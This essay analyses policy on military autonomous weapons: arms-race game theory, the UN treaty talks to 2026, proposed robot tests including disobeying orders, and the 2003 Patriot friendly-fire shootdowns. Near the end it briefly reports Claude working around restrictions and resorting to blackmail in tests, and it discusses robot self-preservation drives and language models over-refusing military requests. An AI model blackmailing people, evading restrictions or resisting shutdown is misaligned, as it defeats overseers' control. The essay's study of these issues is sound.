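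The figure of 473 strikes is not enough to establish the causal claim, since nobody knows how many the United States would have ordered if each had put a pilot in danger. But Brecher and colleagues had the same worry, and no one in the exchange disputed it. Hurst also reached a conclusion close to theirs, that the arms race had begun and liberal societies had to take part or risk losing an advantage on which their sovereignty might one day depend. Unlike them, he allowed that a framework to limit the spread of the weapons could change that choice.

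### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

Brecher and colleagues called the situation "a sort of prisoner's dilemma". Two rivals each choose between full autonomy and human control. Both dislike full autonomy because people might lose control of the weapons. But each fears facing an autonomous enemy while its own weapons are slower and depend on a radio link. So both automate, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

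The authors added that such dilemmas depend on imperfect information, and that players who know each other's choices and options are much more likely to cooperate. They drew a paradoxical policy conclusion from this, that rivals would be more likely to hold back if the United States had autonomous weapons and everybody knew it.

They gave no payoffs, so the numbers here are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

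| | Rival keeps human control | Rival chooses autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US chooses autonomy** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a true prisoner's dilemma. The United States gets 4 from autonomy and 3 from restraint if its rival shows restraint, and 1 from autonomy and 0 from restraint if its rival chooses autonomy. Autonomy is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so each side gets 1 when both could have had 3. Autonomy still gives the higher payoff when each player knows every number in the table and what the other will do, so the claim that better information would lead to cooperation is wrong for this game.

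Now suppose that each side likes mutual human control best, and that autonomy against a restrained rival comes second.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival chooses autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps human control** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US chooses autonomy** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. The best choice is to match the rival, so a player has to guess what the rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps human control. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and autonomy is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better if *p* is greater than one half. Here information does help, because a player who learns that the rival is restrained has no reason to automate.

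The authors describe the second table when they set up their game. They wrote that full autonomy was unappealing to both sides, and that uncertainty about the other side's decision drove players towards it. In that passage, a player automates because it fears defeat, never to exploit a restrained opponent.

A few paragraphs later, however, they gave the rival the payoffs of the first table. They wrote that America's adversaries care about the ethics of these weapons only as far as it gives them a competitive advantage, and would ignore any ban if autonomy promised supremacy. Such a rival automates no matter what the United States does. The best American reply is to automate as well, and more information only confirms this. But seeing American autonomous weapons would not persuade such a rival to forgo its own. Their case for building the weapons therefore depends on a rival who cannot be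 reassured, which contradicts their prediction that building them would lead to restraint.

Even in the assurance game, the threshold of one half depends on the invented numbers. Brecher and colleagues feared decisive defeat, so they might have rated restraint against an autonomous enemy at −3 instead of 0. Restraint would then be the better choice only if the rival were more than 80% likely to show restraint too. A government can therefore sincerely prefer a world without these weapons and still build them because it has fairly modest doubts about its rival.

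The paper's example of successful cooperation was nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. It points to a way out of the dilemma in the first table, though a different one from the paper's. The two countries dealt with each other for decades, and each could roughly count the other's missiles. Suppose the rivals play the first game repeatedly, and each keeps human control until the other automates, then automates for good. Automating first gains a side 1 point once (4 instead of 3) and loses it 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each side values the next round at more than a third of the present one, neither gains overall by automating first.

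This bargain works only if each side can see that the other has cheated, and if the victim survives to respond. Neither is certain with autonomous weapons. Two drones of the same model can look identical even if only one has the software to pick its own targets, so nobody can count autonomous weapons from a satellite as they could count missile silos. To threaten a response, a country only needs to be able to build the weapons reasonably fast. A force already in service might undermine the bargain, since a rival who sees it cannot tell that the United States is holding back.

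Hurst's remark about brief advantages also applies here. If the United States got 4 for half of the relevant period and 1 for the rest, after the rival had caught up, it would average 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The temptation in the first table would then disappear, unless a government expected to win a war during its short lead.

### Whether rivals would hold back

The argument for restraint therefore depends heavily on what rivals are likely to do. Brecher and colleagues told readers, partly as a joke but with a serious warning, to expect battalions of autonomous Russian robots on the battlefield in 2018. No such battalions appeared. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts, according to activists, but that a widespread rollout had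 not happened. The delay may be due more to difficult engineering than to Russian ethical restraint.

The evidence about China is better, because its officers and defence engineers discuss military AI in their own professional journals. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 58 such articles from 2016 to 2020. The Chinese writers expected AI to improve the detection and striking of targets, but also to undermine strategic stability by making miscalculation more likely and retaliation harder. Many overestimated what American military AI could do, which CSET compared to the "missile gap" fears of the Cold War.

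A later study from the same centre, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), reviewed 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote 20 of them. Some contributors argued that AI could not make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants. Others feared that it would escape commanders' control, escalate a crisis, or attack civilians or Chinese troops. They also considered it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and worried that China, which had not fought a war for four decades, lacked the combat data to train one.

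These worries are much the same as Schieman's and the Pentagon's, which is some evidence against the view that caution about autonomous weapons is a Western luxury. But most of them concern machines that do not work well enough, and better machines would remove them. The writers generally wanted China to develop the technology despite the risks. To deal with jammed communications, some wanted stronger networks, while others made the same argument as Brecher and colleagues, that drones should have more autonomy so that they depend less on a link.

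Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they mentioned obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are in the PLA. He did not claim that the writers had influence, and he noted that censorship may have removed some opinions. What officers publish may also differ from what their government buys. Kania (2020) reviewed China's progress and found the path of its autonomous weapons uncertain. In testimony, CNAS (2024) cited the Pentagon's judgment that the PLA was pursuing greater autonomy for its uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and cautioned that the size of China's drone industry is little indication of how far those drones can act alone.

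More recent evidence is mixed. The PLA is developing drone swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate an attack. Chinese leaders do not fully trust their chain of command, and procurement documents show growing interest in AI that supports and speeds up decisions. This fits Work's hypothesis fairly well. But debate about the dangers of military AI has continued. Yuan (2026), in a policy brief on Chinese views of the technology, covers arguments about its risks as well as its benefits, including in the control of nuclear weapons. A commentary on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, warned that high-speed combat could move too fast for human commanders and turn an isolated incident into a military confrontation.

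CSET found that Chinese experts often justified faster research by pointing to the gap between China and the United States. If they make the same argument to their superiors, an American force of autonomous weapons is more likely to speed up China's research than to persuade China to hold back. CSET also said it was unclear whether China would hold back if the United States did.

Russia's public position is easier to establish than its military's thinking. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the position. The Russian delegate said that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages. A government could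 hold this position and still build almost any autonomous weapon. Because this is a diplomat's statement, the professional writing of Russian officers would be a better guide to the military's thinking.

This evidence suggests that Chinese specialists distrust unreliable autonomous weapons but would probably want reliable ones, which is roughly the American position too. It counts against the idea that enemies are untroubled by the risks and already racing ahead, but it does not justify putting the chance of a rival's restraint above one half, let alone at 80%. A unilateral American decision never to develop such weapons would therefore be a poor bet. It would be much better to continue research and delay their use until they are dependable, which the 2012 directive already allowed.

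### Whether a treaty would tie American hands

Brecher and colleagues cited the Ottawa Treaty as a warning, writing that the United States had "acquiesced to a self-limiting agreement regarding mines and cluster-munitions" and now regretted it. In fact, the United States never joined the treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, or the separate convention on cluster munitions. The restriction in force in 2016 was a national policy, announced in 2014, against using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. A later administration reversed it in 2020 without having to leave any treaty.

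The other example is stronger. In the 1930s the major powers agreed on rules for submarine warfare, and both Germany and the United States abandoned them once the war made it worthwhile. The rules limited only how submarines could attack merchant ships, so both navies already had boats capable of breaking them. The episode suggests that a promise about the use of autonomous weapons might not survive a major war. It is weaker evidence about an agreement not to build a capability at all, because a government that abandoned one would still need time to build the weapons.

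The three authors were worried about a treaty that campaigners hoped to get from the United Nations. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision, which led to informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years. In December 2016, four months after the essays, the members set up a formal group of governmental experts.

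Progress was slow. After one early session, the campaign group Reaching Critical Will complained in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that both countries had objected even to references to human control. In 2023 the members asked the expert group to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible "instrument", without saying whether it would be binding. The expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This description is close to the Pentagon's definition.

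Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them members of the convention.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, with the United States, Russia and China agreeing. The report describes the weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires control and human judgment to ensure that forces obey that law. It also covers measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The American delegate told the meeting that the passages on control and human judgment were a critical advance. But Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. Panama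 regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment, and reminded the meeting that the report's elements were not binding.

At the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin negotiations on a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the drafts, although Løvold advocates a treaty and is not a neutral witness. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday its main terms were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. During Friday night its supporters gave up "protocol" and proposed an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", then one that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase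 and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30 in the morning.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether the instrument will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while acknowledging that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Activists quoted by ABC News accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the outcome to the two countries' opposition.

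Brecher and colleagues were right to expect that Russia would resist binding limits. Their larger fear was a treaty that would restrain the United States but not its adversaries. Ten years of talks have not produced one, and the CCW cannot, because no agreement can pass there without American consent. Russia has openly refused to be bound, rather than signing a treaty and cheating on it. The talks have produced no binding limits, so they provide no evidence about whether states would cheat on them.

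The talks also make it hard to present the United States as the scrupulous party. In November 2026 it was on the same side as Russia. A Russian or Chinese planner estimating the chance of American restraint would have found little reason to raise the estimate, and might have concluded about the United States what Brecher and colleagues concluded about Russia and China. Russia's refusal is therefore weak evidence of its real preferences. A government that would never give up autonomous weapons would have refused, but so would one that expected the Americans to build them anyway.

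States that want binding rules may now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold urges and as other states did for mines and cluster munitions. The United States could decline to join, as it did with those treaties. The new treaty would then not bind it, though it might have trouble fighting alongside allies who had joined.

The 2016 essay also rejected only a treaty that "absolutely prohibits" autonomous weapons. Many governments in Geneva want something different. France, for example, told the September meeting that it favoured prohibiting some of these weapons and regulating the rest. A rule that every autonomous weapon must have limits of time and area, and controls its operators understand, would add little to what the Pentagon already requires of its own designers. Schieman suggested in 2016 that the directive could serve as a basis for international rules. Such a rule would be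 more useful to the United States if inspectors could check that others were following it, but nobody has yet shown how they would find a targeting mode hidden in a drone's software.

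## The 2016 proposal to set design goals ahead of policy

Hill, who had called for autonomous weapons with two co-authors in August 2016, returned to the subject that December with Gregg Thompson, an army colonel who taught at the same war college. Hill and Thompson (2016) argued in *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind* that the Pentagon should first work out what would make robots better than human units at fighting, and then direct research at those goals, even where current policy, fear or software stood in the way. They proposed five tests as goals and ended with two open questions.

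### The battleship and the promise

Hill and Thompson opened with the programme for the Army-Navy football game of 29 November 1941. The caption under a photograph of the battleship USS *Arizona* included the words "no battleship has yet been sunk by bombs". Eight days later Japanese aircraft sank the *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor. Hill and Thompson concluded that people mistake the limits of their theories for limits in nature.

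They thought Ashton Carter, by then defence secretary, was making the same mistake when he said that the United States would "always have a human being in decision-making about the use of force". They accepted that the software of 2016 could not tell targets apart well enough to justify lethal autonomous weapons, and that people had good cause to dread such weapons. But they claimed that promising to keep a human in the loop would constrain development, so that the United States might discover what was possible later than its adversaries. They did not explain how a promise about use would hold back research. Presumably engineers would design every weapon around an operator, and nobody would pay for work on a weapon that the Pentagon had promised not to use.

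The comparison with the battleship is weak because the caption was about what aircraft could do, while Carter was promising what the United States would do. A person can believe that machines will one day choose targets better than soldiers and still want a soldier to choose. Carter's words also did not require a human in the loop, since a commander who decides to activate a weapon in a certain area is arguably deciding about the use of force.

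Pearl Harbor is also a case in which the sceptics happened to be wrong, but enthusiasts can be wrong too. The Russian robot battalions in Hill's August essay never appeared, and American engineers worked for some fifteen years on a nuclear-powered bomber before the government gave up on it in 1961. An official deciding what research to fund would want to know how often sceptics turn out to be wrong and how much it costs to find out, and could not learn either from one famous surprise.

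The history behind the caption supports Hill and Thompson's argument better than the caption does. In 1921 American army bombers sank a captured German battleship in a trial off Virginia. Critics objected that the ship was at anchor, with no crew to repair damage or shoot back. The trial showed that bombers could sink a battleship, which many naval officers had doubted. People could still reasonably argue about how much it proved, and much the same is true of the robot trials of 2026.

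### The hostage rescue test

The first test puts a team of robots through a series of hostage rescues. To pass, the robots must finish faster than the best human teams and make fewer mistakes. They have to tell captors from hostages in cramped, confusing rooms where sensors work badly. They also have to shoot too quickly for a human in the loop to approve the shot or a human on the loop to intervene.

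No published trial comes close to this. The nearest was in January 2026 on a snowy test range in Sweden, where a small BAE Systems drone chose and struck an armoured engineering vehicle. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), software from Scaleout Systems detected several objects, ranked the vehicle as the most valuable, and flew the drone over to drop an explosive on it. People had set the mission's parameters, and a pilot with a live link stood by but did not intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans.

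The Swedish drone attacked without anyone approving the target, which is half of what Hill and Thompson wanted. Harpy and CAPTOR could do that decades earlier, though against narrower kinds of target. Picking a large vehicle out of a few objects on a range is much easier than picking a captor out of a crowded room. Robots have also taken part in real assaults. Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* reports that a Russian unit released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking its positions without infantry. But footage cannot show whether software or a distant operator chose the targets.

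Tests of AI judgment have been discouraging. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had off-the-shelf language models choose targets in simulated conflicts. Every model attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios. The best of them avoided egregious errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when several tactical goals competed. These models were making staff decisions, which allow far more time than a rescue does.

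Only this test has a clear pass mark, which makes it possible to estimate how many rescues the robots would need to pass. If the best human teams harmed a hostage in 2% of rescues (an invented figure), robots that were only as good would have a 0.98ⁿ chance of completing *n* rescues without harming one. That chance first falls below 5% at 149 rescues, so the robots would need 149 flawless rescues before observers could be reasonably confident that they were better. If they made one mistake, they would need 236 rescues in total. The buildings would have to vary, because software could learn a single layout. The testers would also have to decide what counts as a mistake, because robots could avoid shooting hostages by never firing.

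### The paratrooper test

On D-Day, American paratroopers landed scattered behind the Normandy defences, out of contact with their commanders, and formed improvised units and fought. The second test scatters robots in the same way, without communications, and requires them to form teams and achieve an objective. Hill and Thompson set no time limit or success rate. Nobody can watch, redirect or stop the robots during the test, so the human is out of the loop. Hill and Thompson believed that Pentagon policy forbade even developing such machines, though the directive's lost-communications clause only set a condition for skipping senior review.

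To pass, each robot would have to find its neighbours, learn what they can see and carry, divide up the work, and divide it again when one of them disappears. A common method is an auction, in which each robot estimates how much effort a task would take and the lowest bidder gets the task. This works if the robots can exchange messages. If jamming splits them into two groups, both may attack the same target, or each may leave it to the other. The test's difficulty therefore depends on how much local radio contact the testers allow, which the essay does not specify.

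The closest trial took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, with four off-road vehicles from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, describe one vehicle climbing a hill, spotting a possible target and stopping, after which two others moved up in support. A simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away. An operator had sent the team out after seeing satellite images of a simulated threat, according to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026). DARPA's Jason Gregory said the robots moved and detected targets by themselves but would not fire until a human ordered it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

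The vehicles at Fort Knox cooperated, but they set out as a team and kept in touch with their operator, so the hardest parts of the paratrooper test went untried. Other trials also left those parts out. The head of boat-builder HavocAI told Burgess (2026), in *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises*, that six of its uncrewed boats had escorted an army ship and responded autonomously to an approaching vessel. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes software that lets drones work together under a single operator. Developers are reducing the number of people needed per robot, but Hill and Thompson wanted robots that could operate without any.

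### The improvised equipment test

In Hill and Thompson's third test, a team of robots faces a problem its designers did not foresee and must modify or build equipment from whatever is at hand. They named the test after B.A. Baracus, the mechanic in the 1980s television series *The A-Team*, who usually got his friends out of trouble by turning an ordinary vehicle into an armoured car. They also gave a real example from 1944, when American soldiers modified Sherman tanks to break through the hedgerows of Normandy. The test has no pass mark, and Hill and Thompson accepted that its difficulty could vary.

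The robots would have to work out why their equipment was failing, then design, make and fit new parts. Humans would lose some control over the weapon's design, which is largely separate from control over when it fires. Lawyers and testers approve a particular weapon, and a robot that has fitted itself with a new sensor or warhead is no longer the weapon they approved. The directive requires its safety features to be rechecked, but nobody could do this behind enemy lines. Robots that built only ramps and spare wheels would raise few such problems.

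Manufacturing has become very fast, but people still run it. *瑞典AI無人機成功自主攻擊 2026年試驗展無人干預* (林, 2026) reports that the Swedish drone took less than ten minutes to design and that a mobile factory finished it within 24 hours. If so, a force could soon produce new drones near the front, though the Swedish drone did not design or repair itself. The US Army is giving the work of adaptation to soldiers. *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026) cites the Special Forces' training chief as saying that battlefield autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. Of the five abilities, this one seems furthest from a military demonstration.

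### The spontaneous doctrine test

Doctrine is the shared way of fighting that an armed force writes down and teaches. In Vietnam, American commanders had early success moving massed infantry by helicopter, until their opponents began avoiding open battle and the Americans had to change methods again. Hill and Thompson wanted robots that could make such changes themselves, and faster. Their fourth test gives robots the wrong organisation or equipment for a situation and lets them experiment with different ways of fighting.

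The 2016 proposal gave no measure of success beyond finding methods that suit the conditions better. A human would still set the objective but would no longer decide how the robots pursue it. Commanders rely on doctrine to predict what neighbouring units will do, so they could mistake an unfamiliar manoeuvre by friendly robots for an enemy attack. This measure also rewards emergent behaviour, which the directive treats as a danger.

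It matters a great deal whether the robots would experiment in a simulation or on a battlefield. In a simulation, software can try a tactic thousands of times with few resources, but it may learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Battlefield experiments give real-world results, but each failure causes real losses. Hill and Thompson did not distinguish between the two settings, although officers could study and approve tactics from a simulation before anyone used them.

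Current aircraft trials are about carrying out tactics rather than inventing them. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems already routinely fly mock dogfights at close range, and combat beyond visual range is the next step. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Shield AI's software has since flown several uncrewed fighters in formation and through beyond-visual-range tactics against other aircraft.

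Planning software is closer to the spirit of the test. In July 2026 the US Army tried out COA-GPT, a generative AI system that proposes and compares courses of action, at a large exercise in California. The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that the system's programme manager stressed it was not replacing soldiers. Planners choose among the options, so the software can suggest an unusual way of fighting but cannot act on it.

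### The disciplined initiative test

For the last test, researchers give robots orders that do not fit the situation, cut them off from their commanders, and see whether they follow the orders or devise something else. Hill and Thompson had in mind both disciplined initiative, the US military term for departing from the letter of an order to serve the commander's purpose, and disobeying an order that is illegal, immoral or excessively risky. A robot would have to understand why its commander gave the order, notice that the reason no longer applied, and judge law and morality. Unlike in the other tests, the robots may also change the objective set by a human.

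As proposed, the test includes only bad orders, so a machine that disobeyed every order would do well. Researchers would have to add sound orders, including some that would look wrong to a robot with a partial view of the situation, and agree beforehand on the right response to each order.

Even a fairly accurate robot could be wrong most of the times it disobeys an order. Suppose that 10 orders in 1,000 are bad, and that the robot rejects 90% of the bad orders and 5% of the good ones. It would reject 9 bad orders and about 50 good ones, so roughly 85% of its refusals would be unjustified. For most refusals to be correct, its designers would have to make it reject fewer than about 0.9% of good orders. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise whenever bad orders are rare.

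Computer scientists study justified disobedience, mainly in simple models and with assistants such as guide robots in mind. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software with built-in directives. If a user's command would violate a directive, the software changes the plan while still trying to achieve what the user intended, much as a guide dog refuses to step into a busy road. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a human leader and a machine follower as players in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader moves first and the follower responds. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that the disobedience a machine is allowed should depend on its level of autonomy. All three are far from producing a robot that could judge a company commander's order under fire.

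*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) adds that humans should be able to override some of machines' refusals, because machines are sometimes wrong. That is a sensible safeguard for a household robot, but Hill and Thompson's test cuts the link between the machine and its human operators, so they could not override a refusal.

Language models already refuse military requests, though mostly for the wrong reasons. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found that one model flatly rejected 98.2% of questions written by army and special forces veterans. *WARBENCH* found no connection between how often a model refused and how well it followed the law when it did answer. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Hill and Thompson and counts every refusal as a failure. That is reasonable for a test of legal knowledge, but training a model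 only to score well on it might remove the justified refusals along with the rest.

AI agents also disobey when they should not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions without good reason. To an observer, such behaviour can look just like initiative. A record of the robot's reasons would help investigators afterwards, but a commander without a communications link to the robot could not read it in time.

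It would be safer for designers to separate the two kinds of disobedience, allowing a robot to hold fire against orders but forbidding it to exceed them. A robot that wrongly holds fire usually loses a target, while one that wrongly exceeds its orders may attack people nobody meant to attack. Missile defence is an exception, because a mistaken refusal to fire could sink the ship.

### Self-preservation and a single mind

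Hill and Thompson's first closing question was how a robot should value its own survival. They expected good robots to be expensive and thought they would need both a desire for self-preservation and the ability to recognise when to sacrifice themselves. An army would waste machines that lacked this desire, but machines unwilling to sacrifice themselves would avoid necessary risks.

Armies have since found a simpler answer for many tasks: they buy cheap robots and expect to lose them. *Preparing for the future fight* (Welch, 2026) describes a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that sacrificed robots instead of soldiers while breaching obstacles in an exercise. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg tried out low-cost breaching robots meant to be expendable in August 2026. An uncrewed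 fighter is harder to treat as expendable, but it does not need a desire to survive either. Its software can weigh the price of the aircraft against the importance of the target, using values that a commander sets and can change.

A real drive to survive could be dangerous in a weapon that is also permitted to disobey, because it might refuse to be switched off. Civilian developers treat such a drive as a fault. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that when Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. According to the article, Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way.

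The second question was how best to use an AI that could spread one "mind" over many machines in the air, in space, on land and at sea. Hill and Thompson argued that armed forces divide war into these domains only because human understanding is limited. Limited understanding partly explains the separate headquarters and budgets, but submarines and aircraft also differ because water and air do, and radio barely penetrates the sea.

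The Fort Knox trial was a small step in this direction. It linked satellite images to ground vehicles, which DARPA called a first, though the images went through a human operator. The uncrewed fighters flew as a group, but all in the same domain. A single mind would also need constant, fast communications, and the paratrooper test assumes these have failed. To meet both goals, machines would have to act as one when connected and separately when not, and their commander might not know which they were doing. A fault or a successful hack in the shared software could also affect every machine at once.

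### Limits on research and limits on fielding

A limit on fielding keeps a machine out of service until somebody approves it, but engineers can still find out what the machine can do, which a limit on research would prevent. Hill and Thompson's best argument, that people misjudge what is possible, applies only to limits on research, and the 2012 directive imposed hardly any. Laboratories could have attempted all five tests before the directive's senior review applied. Hill and Thompson named no project that Carter's promise had stopped.

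However, they wanted more than research. They called for "operationally effective" weapons that would give the United States immediate superiority and a strong position in later arms-control talks. The Pentagon would have to field such weapons, or be able to do so very soon, to achieve this. The case for doing so rests on the August essay's arms-race argument, and the battleship example does not support it.

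Researchers can learn how good the software is while keeping a human in the loop. At Fort Knox, they could have recorded which targets the software would have attacked, without letting it fire, and compared its choices with the operator's. This would have shown how often the two disagreed and which was right. The comparison would be less useful for hostage rescue, where waiting for the operator changes what happens next, but researchers could run that test with dummies and harmless ammunition.

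Research is hard to separate from fielding in practice. A working prototype makes the remaining cost smaller and more certain. It also gives the manufacturer something to sell and the troops who tried it a reason to ask for more. The vehicles at Fort Knox could already find a target and pass it to an operator, so letting them attack without approval might take little more than new software. An official who wanted to keep the approval step would then have to justify restricting a machine that visibly worked, possibly during a war.

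Some recent programmes have moved quickly from trial to service. Two German attack drones passed live-fire tests in November 2026, and the procurement office planned the first deliveries before the end of the year (Höller 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The driving software in the Fort Knox vehicles came from a DARPA research programme that is now handing its results to the Army and Marine Corps after four years of experiments (Inside Unmanned Systems, *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*).

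But speed alone does not prove that prototypes create the demand. The German trials were a step towards deliveries that officials already had in view. Trevithick (2026) explains in *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors* that the US Army tested prototypes in Morocco in October 2026 because its forces had already asked for autonomous sensors and weapons or jammers on an accelerated timeline. Officials can also reject a working weapon, as the abandoned LOCAAS shows.

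Human Rights Watch has argued for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. If prototypes do create pressure, banning development makes some sense. But most of the research has other uses. DARPA suggests that vehicles like those at Fort Knox could carry food and ammunition or help to evacuate the wounded, and they would need the same software to cross rough ground and avoid the enemy. A ban narrow enough to spare that work would mainly cover the software that turns a detection into an attack, which is a small part of the whole and easy to hide.

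A more practical safeguard would be to decide before the research starts what result would justify fielding a weapon, and for which task. The hostage rescue test could work this way. Robots that beat the best human teams over hundreds of varied rescues would be worth considering for that job, though not for patrolling a city. The other four tests have no pass mark, so people would decide whether to field a weapon just after watching an impressive demonstration.

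## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Patriot air-defence missile had been in service for nineteen years, and soldiers sat at the controls of every battery. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The two shootdowns are a good test of whether human supervision makes a weapon safe.

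A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, as describing automated operations with a "man-in-the-loop" override, though a person who can only stop a shot is on the loop rather than in it. The Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force reviewed Patriot's part in the war, says that the system's job was to destroy ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's signal.

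### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. The software had displayed that symbol because the Tornado's flight path matched its criteria for such missiles and because the aircraft had not answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically.

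The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The track met every criterion and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so they launched. The missile killed both men on board the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

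The board found that several safeguards had failed at once. The classification criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and no cockpit warning alerted the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power would presumably not have replied to that signal either.

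The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board listed this "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the crew was working alone, not that the weapon chose its own targets.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's officials said the transponder's failure had led the system to misidentify the aircraft, and its investigators found that the crew had followed procedures. The failure explains why the Tornado did not register as friendly, but the broad criteria are needed to explain why the software took a fighter-bomber for a missile.

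### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but no one was killed.

By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews therefore put their launchers on standby but could leave the system in automatic mode. The system would then fire only after somebody returned a launcher to ready.

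On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's reconstruction of the shootdown. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. They downed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, CBS News reported.

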